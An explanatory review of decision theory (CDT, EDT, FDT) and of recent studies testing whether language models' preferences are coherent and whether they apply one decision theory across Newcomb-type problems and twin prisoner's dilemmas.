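# Pressures that could turn an AI system's scattered decision habits into one decision rule

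## What it would mean for scattered habits to become one decision rule

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. It mainly produces decision rules, which are procedures that map an agent's beliefs and preferences to a choice in every situation. People rarely live by one, and a trained AI system may not contain one either. A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, learns first to continue human text and then to produce outputs that score well. Both stages can leave it with heuristic policies, which are habits of choosing that fit a familiar kind of situation and don't derive from a general rule. These habits can conflict. Consolidation occurs when one decision rule replaces several conflicting heuristic policies.

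An AI system's behaviour is easier to predict if its habits have become one rule, because a few observed choices then support forecasts about situations nobody has tried. A system that still runs on separate habits has to be tested in each new kind of situation.

### One model, two answers

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs as follows.

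| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays against a copy of itself. Each copy chooses to cooperate or defect, and they cannot communicate.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | +1 each | agent −1, copy +2 |
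| Agent defects | agent +2, copy −1 | 0 each |

David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the twin dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the copy's act in place of the prediction. A player's cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates, but doesn't cause it to.

A language model might have encountered these two structures in different contexts. When asked about Newcomb's problem by name, it takes one box and explains that people who take one box end up rich. Later it is given the commercial task of running a stall at a one-day fair. The only other stall sells the same goods and is run by an instance of the same model, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), reading the same sheet. Each vendor posts a price card, HOLD or SLASH, and the payoffs are exactly those of the twin dilemma. The model chooses SLASH because sellers undercut their competitors, its copy does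 the same, and both earn nothing.

That agent is an illustration, but the stalls come from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note on training Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning (RL, which makes outputs more likely when they score above a baseline). In a sample transcript from the first training step, both habits appear in the same reasoning text. It opens with SLASH as the dominant choice, turns to the fact that both vendors are the same model, goes back and forth several times and ends on HOLD. At step 70, the sample transcript for the same prompt ends on SLASH.

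Wording alone can also change people's decisions. They cooperate at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether an experimenter calls it a community game or a market game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) applies this test to language models, keeping the payoffs the same and changing the story.

### What each theory recommends

In all of these theories, the agent maximises expected utility. For each act, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the act with the largest total. The theories differ in which probabilities the agent uses.

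Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. If q is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so CDT recommends taking both. If q is instead the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2q − 1 and defecting is worth 2q, so CDT recommends defecting.

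Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value when the act itself is treated as evidence about the outcome. If a predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one. If a copy matches the agent's act 99% of the time, cooperating has an expected value of 0.98 and defecting 0.02, so EDT recommends cooperating.

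Functional decision theory (FDT) has the agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and pick the output with the best results. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and a good predictor to two calculators working the same sum on opposite sides of the globe, whose answers agree although neither causes the other's. Under FDT, the agent should therefore take one box and cooperate with its copy. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative, recommends the policy that looked best before any evidence came in, and gives the same two answers. In the twin dilemma, if both copies independently cooperate with probability p, each expects a payoff of p² − p(1 − p) + 2p(1 − p), which simplifies to p, so the best policy is to cooperate every time.

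*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* distinguishes CDT from FDT by what stays fixed when an agent supposes that it acts one way or another. Under CDT, everything causally upstream of the act keeps its probability, whereas under FDT, anything that depends logically on the decision function's output, such as a prediction or a copy's act, varies with that output.

EDT and FDT agree on both standard problems, so a model that takes one box and cooperates with its copy might be following either. They disagree on the smoking lesion problem and Parfit's hitchhiker. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself causes no harm. EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, while FDT recommends smoking. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a traveller stranded in the desert only if she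 predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. Once he is in town, paying neither causes the rescue nor adds any evidence of it, so EDT recommends not paying, while FDT recommends paying.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain | smoke |
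| Parfit's hitchhiker, safe in town | keep the money | keep the money | pay |

The table holds for the standard forms. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some refinements of EDT yield an agent that smokes and takes two boxes.

### What coherence requires

An agent is coherent when its choices or stated probabilities agree with one another, as judged by explicit axioms. Most of the requirements come from three axioms of expected-utility theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example for each.

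An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. An official has incomplete preferences if she cannot rank two more people becoming literate against two more people living to sixty, and does not consider them exactly equal either.

Transitivity means that an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. A car buyer violates it if he prefers B to A when comparing their speed, C to B when comparing their safety, and A to C when comparing their beauty. A dealer could repeatedly trade him from A to B to C and back to A, charging a fee each time he completes the cycle (a money pump).

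Independence means that an agent's preference between two gambles doesn't depend on any component they share. Maurice Allais found the famous counterexample in human behaviour. In one version, a ticket is drawn from a hundred. The safe gamble pays $2,400 on every ticket, while the risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the other 66. Many people choose the safe gamble. But if the prize on those 66 tickets is cut to zero in both gambles, many people prefer the risky one, even though both gambles changed in the same way.

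John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a formula for expected utility can represent an agent's preferences over gambles if and only if those preferences satisfy these three axioms and a technical one called continuity.

Two problems arise in applying the axioms to a language model. A model forced to choose always picks an option, so if preference just means choice, the model satisfies completeness automatically. Completeness can be tested only if preference means a judgement behind the choice. The worse problem is that an apparent violation can disappear when the outcomes are redescribed. An Allais chooser may regard "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" as a worse outcome than plain nothing, and on that description he violates no axiom. Such redescriptions are almost always available. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced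 AI?* (2021) points out that any history of behaviour fits some utility function. Calling a model incoherent therefore means little until someone has specified which descriptions count as the same option.

### Coherent preferences without a single theory

The claim that an agent's preferences will become coherent does not imply that the agent will settle on one decision theory, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

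Joyce (1999) proved a representation theorem that derives a formula for expected utility from axioms about preference. The theorem can serve as a foundation for either causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT), depending on how one interprets the probability in the formula. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same theorem for functional decision theory (FDT). Three agents can therefore value money identically and satisfy the axioms, yet disagree about whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem.

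Independence does not break the tie between evidential and causal decision theory, because each camp satisfies the principle as it understands it. If the principle had no restrictions, an agent should always prefer whatever is better in every state. The agent should then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since two boxes beat one whether the opaque box is full or empty. But nobody can accept the principle without restriction. The entry *Decision Theory* at Encyclopedia.com describes a party guest who reasons that drinking is better whether or not he crashes on the way home, and concludes that he should drink. He ignores that drinking makes a crash more likely. Evidential theorists therefore apply the principle only when the act is no evidence about the state, and causal theorists only when the act has no causal influence on the state. In Newcomb's problem the act is evidence about the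 state but has no influence on it, so causal theorists can apply the principle and evidential theorists cannot.

A model that uses two decision theories can also meet all three axioms. Suppose the model from the fairground scores options by the EDT formula whenever a predictor appears and by the CDT formula whenever the story is about trade. Every option then has a numerical score, so a ranking by score is complete and transitive. If the model also values a gamble over such options at the probability-weighted average of their scores, it satisfies independence too.

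Frame invariance, a further coherence condition, covers part of this. It means that an agent evaluates a prospect the same way under logically equivalent descriptions. *Decision Theory* illustrates it with two offers. In the first, a person receives $300 and then chooses between another $100 for certain and a coin toss for $200 or nothing. In the second, she receives $500 and then chooses between giving back $100 for certain and a coin toss over giving back $200 or nothing. Both offers are a choice between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500, yet most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

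A model violates frame invariance if it cooperates with its copy when the prompt says "prisoner's dilemma" but cuts its price when the prompt says "price war", with the payoffs and the copy unchanged. Frame invariance requires the two answers to match, but either answer is acceptable. It doesn't require the model to treat Newcomb's problem the same way, because that problem shares a structure with the price war but isn't a redescription of it. A model can therefore use different decision rules for different topics without being incoherent, but not for different wordings of the same problem.

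Skill at decision theory also doesn't show whether a model follows one decision rule. This is presumably why DTBench, a benchmark on Newcomb-type problems that Epoch AI reports, separates 407 questions with objectively correct answers from 130 about which theory a model favours.

### When mixed answers already follow one rule

An agent can take one box and defect against its copy while following a single rule, so inferring a patchwork of habits from those two choices would be the opposite error. If m is the probability that the prediction, or the copy's act, matches what the agent does, EDT favours taking one box when m is above 0.5005, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. In the twin dilemma, cooperating is worth 2m − 1 and defecting 2 − 2m, so EDT favours cooperation only when m is above 0.75. An agent that follows EDT, trusts the predictor at 99%, and thinks two runs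 of the same model agree only 70% of the time will therefore take one box and defect by cutting its price.

A single view can also give mixed answers for other reasons. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers two embezzlers in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, neither of whom knows much about how the other decides. It argues that their situation is closer to an "impersonal" variant of Newcomb's problem than to the standard one, and that defecting is correct. The argument is about near-strangers, so it doesn't justify defecting against a copy. A CDT agent that rewrote its own decision procedure would also look inconsistent from outside. In the discussion of *Can you control the past*, such an agent takes one box if the prediction came after the rewrite and two boxes if it came before.

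A system's different answers in two cases are evidence of conflicting habits only if its relevant beliefs are the same in both. An observer therefore has to establish those beliefs before calling the system a patchwork of habits. They include how closely the system expects the other party to match it and when it thinks the prediction was made.

### Five pressures and a test for each

Five pressures might turn scattered habits into one rule. Ordinary training and greater scale would do so if a general procedure scored better than a collection of special ones. Other agents might exploit the disagreements between habits, and the losses would give the system or its owner a reason to remove them. Developers can also use consistency training, which rewards a model for giving matching answers to inputs that call for the same treatment. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before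 its answer, can bring two conflicting habits together, as happened in the Kimi transcript, and force the model to choose between them. An agent that can revise its own decision procedure might also notice that its habits conflict and deliberately adopt a single rule.

Anyone assessing one of these pressures has to establish that it exists, that it reaches the system's weights or standing instructions, and that merging the habits is an easier response than a local patch. The second condition matters because a system that suffers a loss will make the same choice next time unless the loss changes its weights or instructions.

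AI Impacts gives a similar list of conditions for incoherence to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the flaw, the realistic loss must be large enough to make fixing it a priority, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences. An outside party with power over the agent, such as its developer, might make the change instead. The page concludes that a pressure towards coherence exists but may be so weak as to be often irrelevant. That conclusion doesn't account for the downsides of becoming coherent. An agent could also meet all four conditions and keep nearly all of its habits, because a repair can be very local. In one of the page's examples, a creature that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one settles on exactly twelve. It then wastes less, but it would still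 treat a predictor or a copy as it did before.

Suppose one person owns both stalls at the fair and notices that neither makes any money. The owner writes the model's instructions, so this pressure can change them. The simplest remedy is to add a line telling the model to hold the price when the other vendor is a copy. Profits recover, but the model still takes one box from predictors, may still defect against a copy over a fishing lake or a shared quota of server requests (two of the other settings in the Kimi experiment), and now has one more habit. Merging the habits into one rule takes less work only when conflicts keep turning up that the existing patches do not cover, so that finding and fixing them one at a time takes more work than installing a rule that handles them all.

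## Testing whether a model's preferences fit together, and whether larger models do better

The axioms of expected-utility theory apply to preferences, and a language model doesn't come with a list of them. Researchers have to reconstruct its preferences from many small choices. Several recent studies use or adapt the procedure that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out in *Utility Engineering*. (Stated probabilities need a different test, the arbitrage profit that a bettor could guarantee against them.)

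### From single choices to a utility scale

The experimenter shows the model two short descriptions of outcomes, labelled A and B, such as receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%, and asks which state of the world it would prefer. The model may answer only "A" or "B". The experimenter then swaps the two descriptions and asks again, because some models tend to pick the first option, or the second, regardless of what it describes. The experimenter repeats each order several times, usually ten, because a model samples its output at random and may answer differently each time. The share of answers that favour an outcome, averaged over both orders, estimates the probability that the model chooses it.

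A utility model then tries to account for all these probabilities with one scale. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome x is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The agent chooses x over y whenever the draw for x comes out higher, which happens with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A fitting procedure finds the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. If the resulting scale also predicts choices that the fit didn't use, a single ranking describes the model's behaviour well.

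Suppose two models each face three pairs of options 20 times, ten times in each order.

| Choice | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak over horse | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Horse over cloud storage | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Kayak over cloud storage | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

If every variance is one half, the denominator in the formula is 1. Means of 1.05 for the kayak, 0.52 for the horse and 0 for the storage then give predictions of 70%, 70% and 85%, which match Model 1's frequencies.

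Model 2's majority choices form a cycle: kayak over horse, horse over storage, and storage over kayak. No means and variances can reproduce this cycle. The formula gives x a majority over y only when μ(x) > μ(y), so the cycle would require μ(kayak) > μ(horse) > μ(storage) > μ(kayak), which is impossible. With equal variances, the best fit predicts 53% for kayak over horse, 53% for horse over storage and 57% for kayak over storage, far from the observed 70%, 70% and 40%.

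The last step is to draw sets of three outcomes and count how many form a cycle. The three pairs in each set can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce cycles about 25% of the time. A single cycle proves little, because chance alone can produce one. If Model 2 had no preference between the kayak and the storage, the kayak would still win eight or fewer of the 20 choices between them about a quarter of the time.

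### Cycles become rarer in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 500 outcomes with 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, the best of which were GPT-4o and its contemporaries. They measured capability by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Higher-scoring models chose more decisively, and the fitted scale predicted their choices better. The probability of a cycle fell steeply as scores rose, to below 1% in the largest models.

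Two further tests go beyond ranking. The first compares the utility a model assigns to a gamble with the gamble's expected utility. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to judge for itself, for example, which candidates might win an election. In the second test, the model answers an open question, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, and the researchers check whether it names the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance for a long list of options, but utilities fitted to forced choices still often fail to predict a model's answer to an open question.

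The paper's evidence for completeness is weaker than its evidence for transitivity. It uses decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but an agent that is exactly indifferent between every pair has complete preferences and would score zero on decisiveness. The same problem affects its interpretation of order effects. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always picking A, and they show that treating such answers as ties improves the fit for many models. But an exactly indifferent agent would choose whichever option came with a small bonus, and the steps from $1,000 to $3,000 to $10,000 are too large to show whether GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000 or has no ranking there.

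### Choices that the model has to carry out

In Mazeika's prompts, the model chooses between hypothetical outcomes, such as receiving a kayak. People often choose differently when their choices have real consequences, and the same could be true of models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models from ten providers perform whatever they chose.

In one experiment the model reads two questions, names the one it would rather answer, and then answers it. Of the 200 questions, 180 come from the website Quora and 20 are "leisure" questions that the researchers derived from what models write when they may write about anything. In another experiment the options are professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark drawn from 44 occupations, and the model begins work on the task it picks. The researchers cut the work short after 300 tokens (word fragments),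 without warning the model beforehand. Preferences were strong. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, and the gap between its favourite and least favourite kinds of question typically implied a 97% chance of choosing the favourite over the least favourite.

On the Quora-style questions, cycles were again rarer in more capable models. Wang and colleagues measured capability with an index that combines several benchmarks. Across the 20 models, the correlation between capability and cycle frequency was r = −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect downward line. Chance alone would produce a correlation that strong less than 1% of the time. This broadly replicates the earlier finding with newer models and different material.

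Position bias complicates the cycle counts. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate term for each model's tendency to favour the first or second option, and some of these tendencies were very large. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1. The fitted preference scores exclude this effect, but the cycle counts use the raw choices. Because the experiment shuffles which option comes first, a model that always takes the first one is in effect choosing at random within each pair, and about a quarter of its triads will be cycles.

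Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models whose position bias gave them at least a 76% chance of choosing the option in one particular position when both options were equally attractive.

| Cycle probability against capability | Models | Pearson r | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, all models | 20 | −0.67 (p < 0.01) | −0.65 (p < 0.01) |
| Questions, without strong position bias | 14 | −0.60 (p = 0.02) | −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
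| Professional tasks, without strong position bias | 13 | −0.25 (p = 0.42) | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so one or two extreme cases affect it less. It drops the most on the questions. With 14 models, a real correlation of that size would often miss statistical significance, so the smaller sample leaves the trend uncertain but does not refute it.

Wang and colleagues regard the full sample as more representative because they consider a model with intransitive choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is right for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's choices, but the cause matters a great deal for consolidation. All six models that drop out of the question analysis ran without written reasoning, and four of them were among the six least capable. Part of the trend in the full sample therefore comes from the better models having a weaker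 habit of picking by position, which a model can lose while keeping all its other habits.

In scores that exclude position bias, more capable models had stronger preferences between individual questions (r = 0.51) and individual tasks (r = 0.55). Strong preferences can still conflict with each other. Wang and colleagues also mention a concurrent study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* by Yamin, Tang, Horvitz and Wilder (2026), which compared stated with revealed preferences and found only moderate internal coherence.

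### Whether preferences survive a graded change

Cycle counts cover only the options on a fixed list. A model could rank 500 outcomes without a cycle and still choose erratically once someone slightly changes one of them. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) take outcomes from Mazeika's list and arrange seven versions of each so that one property becomes steadily more desirable, with the original in the middle. MINT Lab's slide presentation of the same work, also titled *Incoherent Values?*, includes an example. In the least desirable version, a person feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. In the middle version, the person is happy for ten minutes, and in the most desirable, the happiness is more intense than any the person has known.

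Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the steps rose in the intended order, and 100 of 146 ladders passed. The model under test compares every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each, with the order swapped half the time. For each statement this produces seven win rates, p₁ to p₇. If the model's preferences fit together, the win rate should never fall on the way up:

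p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

A model may have cyclic preferences if it becomes less likely to choose happiness as the amount of happiness increases. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's chance of choosing the happiness option over saving one alligator from death fell from step 3 to step 4 and again from step 6 to step 7. An agent's preferences are cyclic if it prefers being happy to being mildly happy, being mildly happy to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to being happy.

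Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these curves never fell, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. The models still responded to the ladders. The best-fitting non-decreasing curve matched the win rates with an average R² of 0.93 (1 is a perfect fit), and 77.2% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant upward trend. When two steps of the same ladder appeared side by side, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

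These numbers conflict less than they seem to. A curve has six steps and fails if any step goes down. If the steps failed independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that only about 8% of them went down. A fall also doesn't have to create a cycle. If the win rate against the outside statement drops from 95% to 90%, the outside statement still loses both times. A pass isn't always impressive either, because a flat curve counts as one. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, and its average curves are notably flat.

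The lowest score, 10.1%, also needs careful interpretation. It belongs to GLM-4.5 Base, a model that has only learned to continue text, which Ajayi and colleagues scored from its output probabilities instead of from 20 answers. Win rates out of 20 often tie, but exact probabilities almost never do, so even a tiny dip would fail the test. Without that model, the average is 62.8%. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to tell apart, in which case a dip reflects the ladder more than the model.

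Coherence didn't rise steadily with size. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, without written reasoning, the smallest model (Nano) passed on 25.3% of curves, the middle one (Mini) on 54.1%, and the largest on 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised all three scores, but Mini still beat the largest model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, reached 60.0%. Three models from one family are weak evidence about the effect of scale. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, so a small model may have inherited its consistency from a larger one.

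### Whether the leftover inconsistency is noise

A Thurstonian fit treats an occasional cycle as a chance result of sampling from a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) test that assumption directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight models compare pairs from four sets of 50 items, judging which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four prompt wordings, with random letters as labels.

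The test relies on a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose each item has a single score, and every choice adds independent noise of the same kind to the two scores before comparing them. Then if a model chooses i over j and j over k at least half the time, its rate of choosing i over k must be at least as high as the higher of those two rates:

p(i,k) ≥ max( p(i,j), p(j,k) ).

Model 1 in the kayak example satisfies this condition, because 85% is above 70%. Model 2 falls 30 percentage points short. A third model with rates of 70%, 70% and 60% would fall 10 points short even though its preferences contain no cycle, so the test detects inconsistency that counting cycles would miss.

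To see how large a shortfall could arise by chance, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by average win rate and fitted the best non-decreasing curve relating the gap between two items to the probability of choosing the higher-ranked one. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 sets of choices. The real shortfall was larger than expected from the simulations in nearly every combination of model and task. It remained significant when they analyzed each wording and each order separately, so it can't be explained by position bias or mixed wording.

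A model with a single ranking of outcomes can still fail the test, because the test assumes that all items are equally noisy, while Mazeika's formula gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose outcomes x, y and z have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and x has a variance of 3.875 while the other two have 0.125 each. The Thurstonian formula then gives y an 84% chance of being preferred to z, but gives x only a 69% chance, even though x ranks highest. Uneven noise around a single ranking can't produce a true majority cycle, however. Chawla and colleagues report an apparent cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

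Their own explanation is that the model holds several rankings, each consistent on its own. Before each answer it draws ranking k with probability π(k). With probability α(k) it then tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it compares the two items' scores θ in that ranking, so that it chooses i over j with probability

pₖ(i,j) = α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) · 1 / (1 + e^−(θₖ(i) − θₖ(j))).

Model 2 can produce a cycle even though each of its rankings is transitive. Suppose it ranks kayak over horse over storage 40% of the time, storage over kayak over horse 30% of the time, and horse over storage over kayak 30% of the time. Together, these rankings put kayak over horse 70% of the time, horse over storage 70% of the time, and kayak over storage only 40% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in voting in 1785.

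The estimated number of rankings varied widely by model and topic. On the moral dilemmas, it was one for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Gemma 4 31B's estimate rose to about three for jokes. The exact counts deserve little weight, because the highest estimates are close to the method's limit of five, and in simulated data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. The mixture's predictions are better evidence than these counts. When Chawla and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted choices on them at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

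A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking puts Denver 41st among the 50 cities, while two others put it third, which reflects conflicting beliefs about a fact. Multiple rankings also don't explain all of the inconsistency. A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas, but those choices still fell short of strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance allows, under every wording and order. Uneven noise could be responsible, as could noise that affects several comparisons at once. Chawla and colleagues say they can't separate the second kind from multiple rankings.

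### Why the studies disagree, and what bears on consolidation

The studies disagree partly because they set tasks of different difficulty. A list that runs from a kayak to an asteroid strike contains many easy pairs, which rarely form cycles, while a ladder consists of near neighbours by design. Mazeika's procedure narrows this difference by steering its questions towards close pairs. The scores also have different units, so the same model could have cycles in under 1% of triads and dips in 40% of seven-step curves.

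Requiring models to carry out their choices probably matters less. Wang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction as Mazeika and colleagues did, and the trend weakened but didn't reverse when they removed the models with strong position bias. In both designs, the model also chooses a letter before that choice has any consequences.

The range of models tested may explain more of the conflict over scale. Mazeika's sample runs from models with half a billion parameters to the best models of 2024, so some of the improvement could come from models becoming able to understand the question. The three GPT-5.4 models are all far beyond that stage. There is good evidence that competent models have fewer cycles than very weak ones, but poor evidence that coherence keeps rising with size among competent models.

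A low cycle count is the least informative of these results about consolidation, since a model can reach it by becoming more decisive or by no longer choosing according to position. The ladder results are more relevant. A model that derived its choices from one rule should handle a newly written option as well as one from the original list. Instead, the models ranked two steps correctly when comparing them directly, but often misplaced the same steps when comparing each one separately with an alligator. Their answers depend on the kind of comparison, as one would expect from heuristic policies.

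The mixture model comes closest to counting habits, because consolidation should shift its weight towards a single ranking. But Chawla and colleagues fitted it to one task at a time, so an AI model with one ranking for dilemmas and another for jobs would score a perfect 1 on both. They also fitted it only to finished models. None of these tests includes a predictor or a copy of the AI model, so a model with a single ranking of outcomes could still have both causal and evidential habits of choice. A stronger test would fit the mixture to items from several tasks at once, at successive points in the same model's training, and check whether the weight on the extra rankings falls.

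## Testing whether a model applies one decision theory across problems

A test can detect a mix of causal and evidential habits only if it uses problems that involve predictors or copies of the decision-maker. In some tests the model gives its opinion on these problems, and in others it has to choose.

### What DTBench asks

DTBench contains 537 multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-type problems. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote most of them from scratch. Epoch AI puts the score from random guessing at 40% on the 407 capability questions. It puts the highest achievable score at or near 100%, because a second expert checked every answer.

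A capability question might describe a twin prisoner's dilemma with the fairground payoffs, give a 70% chance that the copy makes the same choice, and ask what EDT recommends. EDT recommends cooperating only if that chance is above 75%, so the correct answer is "defect". A committed causal decision theorist should give the same answer, because the question asks only what EDT recommends.

The other 130 questions ask for the model's own view. One describes a 2013 survey of LessWrong, an internet forum where FDT has many supporters. Users favoured taking one box over two by about nine to one. The question then asks whether, given this result, the model agrees more with EDT or CDT.

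Each attitude answer counts as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Cooperating with a near-perfect copy would count as EDT only, and defecting as CDT only. If the copy matched the agent 60% of the time, both theories would recommend defecting, so defecting would count as both and cooperating as neither.

Some questions measure more than decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a 2026 commentary on Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 4.7, includes one about a user called Alice, who asks an assistant to check a machine-learning program. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT prescribes than as EDT does, and the question is whether it must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which is nominally the CDT answer. But a model that prefers EDT might also answer no because it doesn't think Alice needs to know.

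### Skill near the ceiling, and a lean towards EDT

When Oesterheld and colleagues introduced the questions in December 2024, they found that models with more skill at decision theory were more likely to take one box, as were models with higher scores on general tests such as MMLU. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's evaluation of Opus 4.7, which again found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory (EDT).

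Models have little room left to improve on the capability half of the benchmark. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the questions correctly. The index combines DTBench with two other benchmarks, one of which checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions are logically consistent. Even the best models still score well below the maximum on that benchmark. A model can therefore solve nearly every Newcomb-type problem and still contradict itself on other conceptual questions.

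The index leaves out the attitude questions, and Epoch AI reports the share of EDT answers in its data export rather than on the chart. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* gives enough information to calculate the share for Kimi K2.6. Reinforcement learning moved a net 22 answers from EDT only to CDT only, about 32% of the EDT-only answers, so Kimi must have started with about 69 EDT-only answers, or 53% of the 130 questions. The trained model still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so a model's attitudes can shift while its skill stays high.

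A share of 53% is hard to interpret because it could come from a model that reasons evidentially about some topics and causally about others, or from one that follows FDT throughout. FDT agrees with EDT on predictors and copies but with CDT on the smoking lesion. DTBench has no separate category for FDT, although one of its developers has said the team would like to add updatelessness as a dimension.

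That gap matters because the strongest models name FDT as their favourite. When the Kimi researchers asked which decision theory is correct and requested a single overall favourite, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 samples. One commenter suspected that models give the answer the user seems to want, since people who bring up FDT are usually fans of it. The prompt didn't mention FDT, which weakens the objection, but asking which decision theory is correct may itself suggest that the user favours FDT.

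Repeated sampling also matters. On the LessWrong question, Kimi chose CDT in 118 of 997 samples before the reinforcement learning, so a single answer would have misrepresented its usual choice about one time in eight.

### Why one-boxing on the famous puzzle proves little

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025) asked nine models, in one conversation each and with web search off, "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" All nine chose to one-box, though Mistral Small v3.1 first declined to take a view. Their reasons differed. Qwen3 appealed to EDT, while Claude Sonnet 4 compared the problem to playing against a perfect copy of itself.

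The models' answers didn't reflect academic opinion. In a 2020 survey, 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 31% towards taking one, while decision theorists favoured two boxes by 73% to 20%. But LessWrong's users favoured one box by 63% to 7%, and a model trained on a lot of their writing could have learned their preferred answer along with the puzzle.

Seven newer models also chose one box in early 2026, when a user asked each for its "personal" answer to Newcomb's problem. The models came from seven different developers and included Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The test was again informal, and two of the models ran in an account that may have held saved preferences. The user then asked whether the answer would change if the prize in the opaque box were cut from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, and the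 others that answered still chose one.

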